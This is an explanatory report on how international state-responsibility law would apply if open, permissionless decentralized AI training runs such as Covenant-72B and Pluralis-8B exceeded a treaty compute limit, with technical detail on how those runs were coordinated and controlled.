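# State responsibility for permissionless decentralized AI training networks

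## Compute limits, open training networks and the basic rules of state responsibility

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computation that anyone may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups of researchers have proposed that states adopt such a limit by treaty, because the most capable models have so far needed very large amounts of computation. These proposals are mostly aimed at companies with data centers. In a smaller group of projects, volunteers or paid operators in many countries instead lend processors to a shared training run over the internet. In the most open of these projects, anyone who meets the technical requirements may join.

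The law of state responsibility determines when a state has broken an international obligation and must answer for it. If a training run on an open network exceeded an agreed compute limit, any state's responsibility would depend on what the states had promised and whether the run counts as a state's own conduct.

### Measuring training compute

A current AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes small pieces of text or other data, called tokens, and software adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs in a training run is its training compute.

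A simple estimate replaces the counting. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Hence

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP. Where a model uses only part of its parameters for any one token, N is the part in use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token and trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the fullest draft of a compute treaty so far, put the same model at 3 × 10²⁴.

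Chips calculate faster with shorter number formats. To stop developers from gaining extra allowance through their choice of format, Scher and colleagues count the operations performed or their equivalent in the common 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

FLOP measures the total number of operations in a computation. The usual unit for hardware speed is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia data center chip. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100-equivalent, so the combined speed of different, scattered processors can be compared with that of a data center. They calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers and running at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, about 130 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ in ninety days. A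 network that loses time to slow connections would need more H100-equivalents to finish in the same time.

### What the parties to a limit would promise

By itself, a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a state that accepts a compute limit has to pass domestic law to bind a volunteer with a few graphics cards. Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

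Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a threat to human survival. Their November 2025 draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They would rather limit what models can do, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

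A separate ban covers post-training, which is further training of an existing model, when it uses more than 10²³ FLOP. The ban is aimed at models that predate the agreement. By the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many of them had published the parameters for anyone to download. An open network that continued training such a model would therefore be subject to the 10²³ FLOP limit.

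A Coalition Technical Body could change any of these figures, subject to a veto by the United States or China, and its Director-General alone could make an urgent change for thirty days. The paper expects such changes to be needed because, on the estimate it uses, better algorithms cut the computation required for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year.

The draft's undertakings about private persons are spread over several articles.

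| Article | What each party undertakes |
|---|---|
| I | To prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction, and not to engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward it |
| IV(1) | To ban training above the ceilings, not to conduct it, and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct it |
| IV(2) | To report every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, private runs included, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP |
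| IV(2)(g) | On discovering a run above the thresholds, to report it and halt it |
| VIII | To monitor, or to prohibit and prevent, research into decentralized training methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities |

Under a presumption in Article II, unauthorized AI development that violates the limits in Article IV counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever its organizers intended. A party that finds volunteers training a translation model above the ceiling would therefore be bound by the duty to prevent in Article I as well as the ban in Article IV. Parties must also declare any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The twenty definitions in Article II do not include "entity" or "jurisdiction", and they do not settle what it means to "conduct" a run that hundreds of people carry out together.

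Other authors would set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, ten or a thousand times higher. The choice matters for open networks because, on the assumptions used above, a ninety-day run would need about 1,300 H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁵ and about 130,000 to reach 10²⁷. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only some specify a threshold. Its own analysis covers specialized AI chips but not consumer graphics cards, which are among the hardware volunteers are most likely to own.

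### No such limit is in force

As of late November 2026, no internationally agreed compute limit exists. Some domestic laws use compute figures. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This presumption places extra duties on the model's provider, but it does not forbid the training, and it is not a commitment to states outside the Union.

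The United States and China have come closest to a standing forum. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its agenda is modest. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to share practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

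The November 19 summit produced general statements. Xi Jinping called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Chinese state media (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither statement addresses the scale of training.

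Donald Trump's position makes an early limit unlikely. The Straits Times reported that he said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes, a minor outlet, went further in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), reporting that he opposed global regulation of AI outright at the Shenzhen meeting. He and Xi Jinping expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

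A wider group of states has backed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which he launched with the prime minister of Norway on September 21. It asks members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds". The trigger is what a model can do, and the call does not mention training compute. Twenty-two leaders signed at first, and Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, counted more than 30 countries by mid-October. The call is not binding and names no technical thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed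 out.

The compute limit discussed here is hypothetical. This section uses the draft by Scher and colleagues as an example of a treaty that states might conclude. The law of state responsibility already applies to every treaty in force and would apply to this one unless the parties agreed on special rules.

### Distributed, decentralized and permissionless training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes "distributed" from "decentralized" training, terms often used as synonyms, by who coordinates the work. In distributed training, one entity directs chips at several distant sites, as OpenAI did to train GPT-4.5. The company still has a known address and home state, so a regulator can contact it.

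In decentralized training, many independent owners supply the processors, and a protocol (a set of rules built into software) does some or all of the coordinating. In either case, the network depends on newer methods that let each site train for longer on its own before it exchanges results with the others. These methods often cut communication by a factor of as much as 500, which may be enough to make training possible over ordinary internet connections. By mid-2025, several startups had trained models of around 10 billion parameters on processors on different continents.

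Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training by the absence of a central coordinating entity. This is stricter than the practice they describe, because most networks keep either a single server that synchronizes the copies of the model or an organization that assigns work to processors and monitors them. No training protocol had become fully decentralized by mid-2025, although developers had declared it a goal. In practice, the term covers a range from projects coordinated by a company to a possible future network in which the participants' machines coordinate among themselves and continue when any one of them drops out. Kryś and colleagues see "no obvious point of accountability or intervention" in that last kind of network.

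A training run is permissionless if anyone can join without approval from a central authority. Cryptographic proofs and checks by other participants replace trust in known contributors. Open entry makes contributors hard to identify, while the absence of a center makes a run hard to stop, and a project can have either property without the other. If the organizers of a decentralized run choose contributors by name, they hold a list that a government could demand. A run open to anyone may still depend constantly on a server that one company operates.

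The maximum size of such a network is uncertain, and Kryś and colleagues leave the estimate to later research. The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulated proteins, gathered about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. They caution that AI training uses processors very differently from protein simulation, so the project's raw speed would not carry over to training. They also expect large companies to keep the lead, since any technique that helps a volunteer network also helps a company with more chips. But the draft's ban begins below the scale of leading models, so an open training run could violate it without approaching that scale.

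### Article 2 and the two kinds of obligation

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, completed its Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of their content as customary law, which binds states without signature. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations.

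Article 2 requires neither damage nor bad intent, unless the obligation in question does. A run above the ceiling could therefore put a state in breach even if the model it produced was harmless. But the conduct must both be attributable to the state and breach one of its international obligations. If a ministry trained a model of 10²⁵ FLOP, the conduct would plainly be the state's own, but it would not be wrongful if the state had never joined the treaty. If a private club in a treaty state did the same, the treaty would bind the state, but the club's conduct would not automatically be attributable to it. The state would be responsible only if it had a special link to the club, or if something the state itself did or failed to do breached the treaty.

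What counts as a breach depends on the kind of obligation. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about or avoid a certain outcome. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed ships that its parties had to scrap, and a government that kept a listed ship in its fleet past the deadline broke the treaty however hard it had tried to comply. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make a certain effort. A state that hosts an embassy must take all appropriate steps to protect it, and if the police take those steps and a mob still gets through, the state has met its obligation.

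This distinction is easier to apply to some of the draft's undertakings than to others. A party can completely fulfil its duty to ban oversized training by passing a law, and its duty not to conduct such training covers only conduct attributable to the state. The difficult words are "prevents" in Article I and "not permit" in Article IV.

The compute limits can arguably be read as a guarantee. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that a breakout to superintelligence "by anyone, anywhere" must not happen even once, and that the text must be strong enough to prevent an accidental one. They also chose weaker wording elsewhere, as in Article V, which requires parties only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips. On this reading, a forbidden run by private persons within a party's jurisdiction would put that party in breach, however good its enforcement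 had been.

The opposite reading draws on Article IV itself, which requires a party that *discovers* a forbidden run to report and halt it. This requirement would be odd if the party were already in breach once the run passed the ceiling, since it would be reporting its own violation each time. The word "permit" also suggests knowledge, or at least tolerance. According to the Commission's commentary on its Articles, obligations of prevention usually require states to take all reasonable or necessary measures, but not to guarantee that the event will not occur. This reading fits the text of Article IV better, although negotiators who wanted a guarantee could get one by changing a few words.

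Even a guarantee, however, presupposes that someone within a party's jurisdiction conducts the forbidden run. Suppose that 300 people in 40 countries together perform 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on one model. Each supplies an average of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the monitoring threshold and about what a single H100 could do in seven weeks. The average country hosts 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 3 percent of the amount the treaty forbids. No government supplied a chip, approved the project or knew most of the participants. The model exceeds a limit that binds states, but the run cannot be assigned to any one of them.

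## How an open training run works and who can stop or change it

Three hundred people in 40 countries who want to train one model together need common software, training text, a place to exchange results and a rule for deciding whose work enters the model. Anyone who supplies or operates one of these is a coordinator and may be able to change or end the run. The developers' technical reports on two open runs in 2026, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, show who the coordinators were and how much the contributors depended on them.

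### One round of Covenant-72B

The startup Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, in March 2026. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training as the largest collaborative run over the internet so far. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all web text.

Contributors joined through Bittensor, a network built around a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The network is divided into subnets, each with its own task, and pays participants in cryptocurrency tokens for useful work. Covenant AI used Subnet 3. Anyone could register there without approval, but Covenant AI expected each contributor to have at least eight B200s, which are expensive Nvidia data center chips. Few homes contain a server of that kind, so most contributors probably owned or rented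 machines in data centers, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from a blockchain company, described them as "a few dozen anonymous miners on home internet connections".

A round lasted about 21 minutes. At the start, every contributor held an identical copy of the model. Each then trained its copy alone for 20 minutes on its own portion of the text, adjusting the parameters 30 times. Each adjustment used 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, so each contributor processed about 11.8 million tokens per round.

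The contributor's software then subtracted the new parameter values from the old ones. This difference is the update, and without compression it would be as large as the model. SparseLoCo, a method that members of the Covenant team had developed earlier, divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each of these to a 2-bit code and adds 12 bits to record its position. A block then takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, instead of the 131,072 needed for 4,096 ordinary 32-bit numbers. This reduction of just over 146 times matches the figure Lidin and colleagues report. The contributor stores whatever the software left out and adds 95 percent of it to the next update before compressing again, so changes too small to send in one round can build up and be sent later.

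Next, the contributor uploaded the compressed update to its own storage account at Cloudflare, an American cloud company, and gave the other participants access. Nobody had to connect directly to anyone else's machine. A validator, which is a participant that scores contributors' work, examined the updates and selected at most 20 of them. Every contributor downloaded the selected updates and combined them in the same way:

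new model = old model − α × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_R) / R

Here u₁ to u_R are the selected updates, R is their number, and α is a setting called the outer learning rate, which was 1 for most of the run. Suppose one parameter started at 0.50 and three contributors moved it to 0.46, 0.48 and 0.44. Their updates are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06, which average 0.04. With α at 1, the new value is 0.46, the mean of the three local results. Before averaging, the software scaled the updates by reference to their median size to keep any one contributor from dominating.

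Everyone did the same calculation, so everyone began the next round with the same model. Everything except local training took about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy roughly 94.5 percent of the time.

### How the validator scores and Bittensor pays

An open run needs some substitute for trust in known contributors. Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) had introduced Gauntlet with a much smaller model of 1.2 billion parameters. Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, co-wrote that paper.

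The validator measures the model's error on a small sample of text, applies one contributor's update on a trial basis and measures the error again:

score = error before the update − error after the update

A useful update gives a positive score. Testing every contributor in every round would take too long, so validators in the 2025 run tested five per round and kept a running rating of each contributor, similar to a chess rating.

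Since all participants can see the uploaded updates, a contributor might copy someone else's work, or register twice and submit the same file under both registrations. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor its own text to train on. An update trained on that text should reduce the model's error there more than on a random sample, while a copied update should show no such difference. Checks that need less computation catch late files, wrong formats and contributors whose copy of the model has drifted from the validator's. Lidin and colleagues concede that a malicious contributor might still escape detection, or do damage with a single bad update before its rating falls.

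The validator posts its scores to the blockchain, and Bittensor pays the contributors in tokens accordingly. In the 2025 design, a contributor's share depended on the square of its lead over the lowest score:

share = (own score − lowest score)² / the sum of the same quantity over all contributors

A contributor with twice the lead received four times the pay. The rule was meant to make one strong entry more profitable than ten weak ones, and it favored people who could run many chips under a single registration.

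The blockchain played a small part in the training. It recorded registrations and scores and determined payment, while the calculations ran on the contributors' chips and the updates traveled through Cloudflare.

In an average round, 24.4 contributors submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs selected. At least 70 took part over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues got this figure by counting registration numbers on the blockchain, but a number can pass from one contributor to another, so the true figure may be higher. Registration did not require identification, so the count cannot be used to learn the contributors' names or countries.

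The resulting model performed respectably by the standards of 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. The comparison is loose because the models differ in data and training methods, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests that open participation need not ruin a model of this size.

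### Pluralis-8B: one slice for each contributor

Every contributor to Covenant-72B held the whole model, whereas Pluralis Research, another startup, divided its model into slices small enough for consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's software, also called Agora, and the run that trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B. The run used 500 billion tokens and lasted 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026.

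A language model processes text in a stack of blocks, each using the output of the one before it. Pluralis split a stack of 32 blocks into seven stages, with six blocks in each of the first and last stages and four in each of the five middle stages. Each contributor's machine held one middle stage, and about a dozen machines usually held copies of the same stage.

A program called a trainer, which needs no graphics chip, moved the text through these stages. It sent a passage to a machine in the first stage, received intermediate results, passed them to a machine in the second stage, and so on until a machine in the last stage predicted the text and measured the error. The trainer then went back through the same machines in reverse order, and each worked out how its parameters should change. Trainers sent more passages to faster machines and skipped any that failed to respond.

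When the machines in a stage had together processed 2,048 passages, each machine adjusted its own copy of the stage's parameters, so the copies slowly diverged. To limit this, the machines averaged 5 percent of their parameters after every 20 adjustments, or steps. They averaged a different 5 percent each time, covering the whole stage every 400 steps.

This design let contributors come and go. Over the 40 days, 176 operators supplied 330 contributor nodes (single machines). Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures, counting a machine again each time it left and returned. Around step 40,000, a large group of contributors left at the same time. The model's error was briefly disturbed but recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention by Pluralis.

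A newcomer could not affect the model immediately. Its machine downloaded a recent copy of its stage, spent 400 steps absorbing the averages, and then processed text for another 100 steps without influencing the shared parameters. These 500 steps took about seven hours at the run's usual pace of about 50 seconds per step.

### What Pluralis kept in its own hands

Anyone could apply to join the run, but every application went through a single admission service, the Authorizer, which Pluralis operated. It required at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and an approved model of graphics card. It also rejected altered versions of the client software and assigned each machine a stage to hold.

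Pluralis capped the run at 60 contributors at a time. Applicants from 612 internet addresses sent 3.3 million requests, many of them automatic repeats, and 208 addresses gained entry at least once. Most refusals occurred because the run was full, so Pluralis was not choosing contributors by reputation or nationality. But each machine had to authenticate itself, and the company recorded contributor accounts and when their machines were present. It could bar one machine or all machines under one identity.

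Pluralis kept control over contributors after admitting them. The Authorizer gave each machine a signed digital credential that soon expired, and other machines did not interact with any machine that lacked one. Pluralis could therefore remove a contributor by not renewing the credential.

Pluralis also supplied a large part of the hardware. It trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps. After it opened the run, it operated every machine in the first and last stages, which together provided about 30 percent of the run's processing capacity. It also kept four machines in each middle stage. Contributors sent in their parameters and received the averages, which only Pluralis machines calculated.

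These facts do not fully match some of the language in the Agora report. In the introduction, Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity orchestrates the cluster and that no party ever has the full set of parameters. No contributor did have the full set, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and saved regular copies of the model. The report is more precise later, where it states that "this run was not decentralized" and that the run needed specific Pluralis machines. It describes a protocol without central direction as a general goal.

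### Who held which controls

The two runs differ in how many parties controlled them. The entries on halting a run are inferences from each system's design.

| Control | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Covenant AI, though contributors could alter their own copies | Pluralis, whose Authorizer rejected altered copies |
| Setting the data | Covenant AI, which prepared the text and put it in online storage | Pluralis, which chose the text and assigned portions to the trainers |
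| Admitting contributors | Nobody: registration on Bittensor needed no approval | Pluralis, through the Authorizer |
| Selecting updates | A validator, which chose up to 20 per round | Nobody scored them, but Pluralis machines calculated the averages and left out late senders |
| Paying | Bittensor, according to the validators' scores | Contributors received a score and a public ranking; sharing the model's value is a stated aim |
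| Hosting files | Cloudflare, in accounts that the contributors opened | Pluralis, in cloud storage |
| Changing settings | Covenant AI | Pluralis, which could change admission rules while the run was in progress |
| Halting the run | The leading validator, until another replaced it; Cloudflare, until contributors moved elsewhere; probably Covenant AI | Pluralis, by shutting down its machines in the first or last stage |

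The claim that nobody was in charge of Pluralis-8B is wrong on almost every point. Control is harder to show for Covenant-72B, because its developers could not choose the contributors and did not pay them directly. The best evidence that the developers had control is what they did during the run.

Around the 80,000th local training step, fewer contributors were taking part than the plan assumed, and the run needed more time to reach its token target. In response, the Covenant team kept the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps instead of lowering it gradually as planned. This rate determines how far each local adjustment moves the parameters. Near step 110,000, the model's error stopped falling, and the team reduced α from 1 to 0.65. The shared model then moved only 65 percent of the way toward the contributors' average in each round, and progress improved.

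The team also switched the run to better training text for a final phase of about 14 billion tokens. It then produced the chat version of the model outside the open network.

Contributors owned their machines and could rewrite their software, but they followed these changes for financial reasons. If a contributor used different settings or a different set of updates, its copy of the model would drift away from the validator's, and it would lose points and eventually its income. Lidin and colleagues had presented this in 2025 as an advantage of Gauntlet, since it lets the system "easily propagate various control mechanisms".

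Much then depends on who the validator is. On Bittensor, several validators can score the same work, and a consensus procedure combines their scores. Each must stake tokens, which it can lose for dishonest or faulty work. In the 2025 version, however, the validator with the largest stake alone supplied the list of selected contributors and the reference copies of the model. Lidin and colleagues called this a simplification that later versions could decentralize. As long as it remains in place, a wealthier participant could apparently take over the role by staking more tokens.

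Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing the contributors' accounts, because all updates passed through its servers. It had no control over the model's settings or data. Contributors could probably have resumed after a delay, because the software used a storage format that other providers also support.

An individual contributor had very little influence. One update among 20 counted for 5 percent of the average, and when a contributor left, another soon took its place. Covenant AI kept somewhat more contributors active than it needed to cover such departures.

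Stopping a run does not remove what it has already produced. Covenant AI published intermediate and final copies of its model under a license that allows anyone to use them. A new group with enough chips could continue training from one of those copies after the original coordinators stopped.

### Runs with an approved list of contributors

In earlier runs over the internet, the organizers decided who could take part by keeping a whitelist of approved contributors. One such run trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, on one trillion tokens with at most 14 nodes and 112 H100s at a time. Another trained Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Psyche Foundation, on 1.2 trillion tokens.

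These runs resembled Covenant-72B more than the difference in entry rules might suggest. INTELLECT-1 also let nodes join and leave during training. It had nearly as many participants at its peak as Covenant-72B selected in an average round, so open entry did not bring in large numbers. Covenant-72B spent 70 seconds per round on communication, compared with more than eight minutes for INTELLECT-1, even though Covenant-72B's model was seven times as large. Lidin and colleagues attribute the shorter time to better compression.

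The organizers of a whitelisted run know who their contributors are. Pluralis could identify accounts and internet addresses, but it did not know many of its 176 operators. Covenant AI could see registration numbers and storage accounts. If a law had required it to report its contributors, it would have had to change how people joined.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

A dispute over who controlled Subnet 3 became public on April 9, 2026, when Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder and a co-author of both papers on the system, called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie" and directed his criticism mainly at Steeves.

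According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people jointly managed the digital keys for network upgrades, an arrangement that Bittensor had presented as distributed governance. Dare said that Steeves in effect controlled this group and made changes without process or consensus. He also accused Steeves of targeting Covenant AI. In his account, Steeves suspended emissions (new tokens that reward participants) to the company's subnets, removed the team's power to moderate its own chat channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete and conspicuously sold tokens to pressure the company.

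According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend emissions and had no privileges beyond those of an ordinary token holder. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's three subnets because they were not running and were destroying nearly all the tokens intended for contributors. The sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

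On moderation, Steeves said that Dare had retired the channels himself, but acknowledged temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism of the company. Steeves wrote that he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant, and he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person group.

BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's accusations at the time. Both men also had money at stake. The network's main token, TAO, fell 15 percent within two hours of the announcement, and BlockEden.xyz reported that Covenant AI had sold about $10 million worth of it.

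Whichever man was right, a large investor can reduce the income of a team and its contributors without any special access to the software, because the market for a subnet's tokens influences how many new tokens the subnet receives. Steeves accepted that his sales had affected Covenant AI's emissions in this way. If he was right that the three subnets had already stopped running, Covenant AI's conduct is further evidence of how much they depended on the company.

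The unanswered charge about upgrades is the most serious for the control of future runs, because anyone who could single-handedly change Bittensor's software could alter the registration and payment rules for every team that uses the network. *State of Bittensor*, a report by Gaspar from the trading firm FalconX, counts 128 subnets by the spring of 2026.

### Subnet 3 after its founders

Steeves first reacted to the departure by predicting that it would lead to Bittensor's first "headless" subnets. He also announced a new subnet ownership system, in which a team's claim would depend on how long it committed its tokens. Investors would see in advance when an owner planned to withdraw and could shift their support to another team or to a software agent.

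Four days after Covenant AI left Subnet 3, Steeves had rebuilt it from scratch under the name Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, an enthusiastic article in a Bittensor community outlet. He told users on the chat platform Discord that the new subnet would train a model with one trillion parameters, nearly fourteen times as many as Covenant-72B. On April 22, BlockEden.xyz described a plan to train it in roughly four weeks. Whether that run took place is unconfirmed.

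A smaller model did appear, and its description on the hosting site Hugging Face, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, sets out a method quite different from Covenant AI's. Contributors work separately, each training a challenger from the best existing copy of the model. A challenger replaces that copy only if tests show a statistically robust reduction in prediction error. This competition eliminates the averaging round, but someone still has to choose the test, run it and declare the winner.

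Subnet 3 therefore continued after its founding team left only as a new project, with new software, under one of the network's founders. Covenant AI had finished its main run before it left, so the dispute did not show whether that run could have continued without the company. Pluralis-8B began a month later, and its developers were in charge throughout. Neither Teutonic nor Pluralis-8B is an open run that continued after its coordinators withdrew.

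### Degrees of control

Real and possible runs can be placed on a scale according to who can change or stop them.

| Degree of control | Who can change or stop the run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | One organization, which commands all the chips | GPT-4.5 |
| Approved contributors | An organizer, which decides who takes part | INTELLECT-1, Psyche Consilience |
| Open entry with a company-run core | A company, which operates parts that the run cannot do without | Pluralis-8B |
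| Open entry with divided controls | A development team, a leading validator, a storage company and the people who govern the blockchain, each in part | Covenant-72B |
| Replaceable coordinator | Whoever holds the role at the time, until another team takes over | Steeves's ownership proposal, if it works as he described |
| No coordinator | No one person or body; only enough of the contributors acting together | Hypothetical |

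A replaceable coordinator would already complicate enforcement. Even if a government identified the responsible team and the team obeyed an order to stop, token holders could transfer the subnet to a team in another country, and the training would continue.

In a run with no coordinator, participants would have to keep the training text and the model's files on many machines. No single validator could make the final decision on which updates count, and every setting would have to come from a rule in the software or from a vote.

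The settings are probably the hardest part, because the Covenant team twice changed them in response to events it had not planned for. A program could calculate one of those changes, the longer schedule, because it followed almost mechanically from the shortage of contributors. The other, choosing a new value for α when progress stalls, takes more judgment, although a protocol could test several values and keep the best.

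Parts of Agora are already automated. Its machines find one another through a shared directory that they maintain jointly, without a central server. Looking up an entry took roughly nine to ten times as long after contributors joined, but the machines still formed their averaging groups within the time allowed. Machines that repeatedly failed to complete the averaging shut themselves down, so nobody at Pluralis had to remove them.

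Avraham and colleagues add that a change in the model's design has made the first stage light enough that contributors might run it in future. They still use their own stable machines to calculate the averages, because if one of these machines is lost during a round, every participant is left without an average for part of the model.

Their smaller experiments also give some idea of how such a run might be stopped. In tests on a model of about one billion parameters, training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 percent of the expected machines completed the averaging, and recovered once the failing machines were gone. So a contributor that disappears slows training less than one that stays and keeps failing. If a few governments seized the machines on their territory, the rest of the network could probably continue more slowly, provided every stage still had enough machines.

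Somebody must write the software, choose the first settings and start the training, so even a run without a coordinator would have had one at the beginning. That person might later have no more power over the run than any contributor. In that case, a court could still order them to stop the run, but they would be unable to comply.

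## What a compute limit would count when contributors come and go

Published parameter and token counts are enough to estimate the training compute of most open runs. For Covenant-72B, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under half the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Percentage of the ceiling | Who could contribute |
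|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48 | Anyone |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29 | Approved contributors |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 6 | Approved contributors |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.6 | Anyone with suitable hardware, up to a cap |

None of the four would have broken the ban, but all exceeded 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft requires prior approval and monitoring.

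A model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a 100-billion-parameter model that the Bittensor developer Macrocosmos trained on 48 graphics processors in five American data centers. Macrocosmos stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run took only 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total, and was not yet open to outside contributors. The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for decentralized training with a 107-billion-parameter model from July 2025. Its announcement gives no token count, so readers cannot compare the run with a compute limit.

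No open run since July 2026 has a published compute total above Covenant-72B's. The run most likely to have exceeded it is Teutonic-I, the model produced by a competition on Bittensor's Subnet 3. The competition lasted 70 days, from June 2 to August 10, and according to dendriteholdings, each contributor chose their own data, hardware and training time. There is no compute total for it. Because the model has 8.6 billion parameters, the contributors would have needed about 19 trillion tokens between them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 18 times as many as Covenant-72B used. That seems unlikely in 70 days, but no public record rules it out.

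Teutonic has published an untrained starting model for a successor. It has 110 billion parameters, of which about 7.3 billion are used for any one token, and could be trained on almost 23 trillion tokens before reaching the ceiling.

A much larger run is open in the sense that anyone can watch the training live, but a foundation donated the computing time. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a model that uses 23 billion parameters per token and trains on 18 trillion tokens, for a total of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator could easily find the organization in charge.

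### How large open runs could become

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, found in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest of these runs still used about a thousandth as much compute as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

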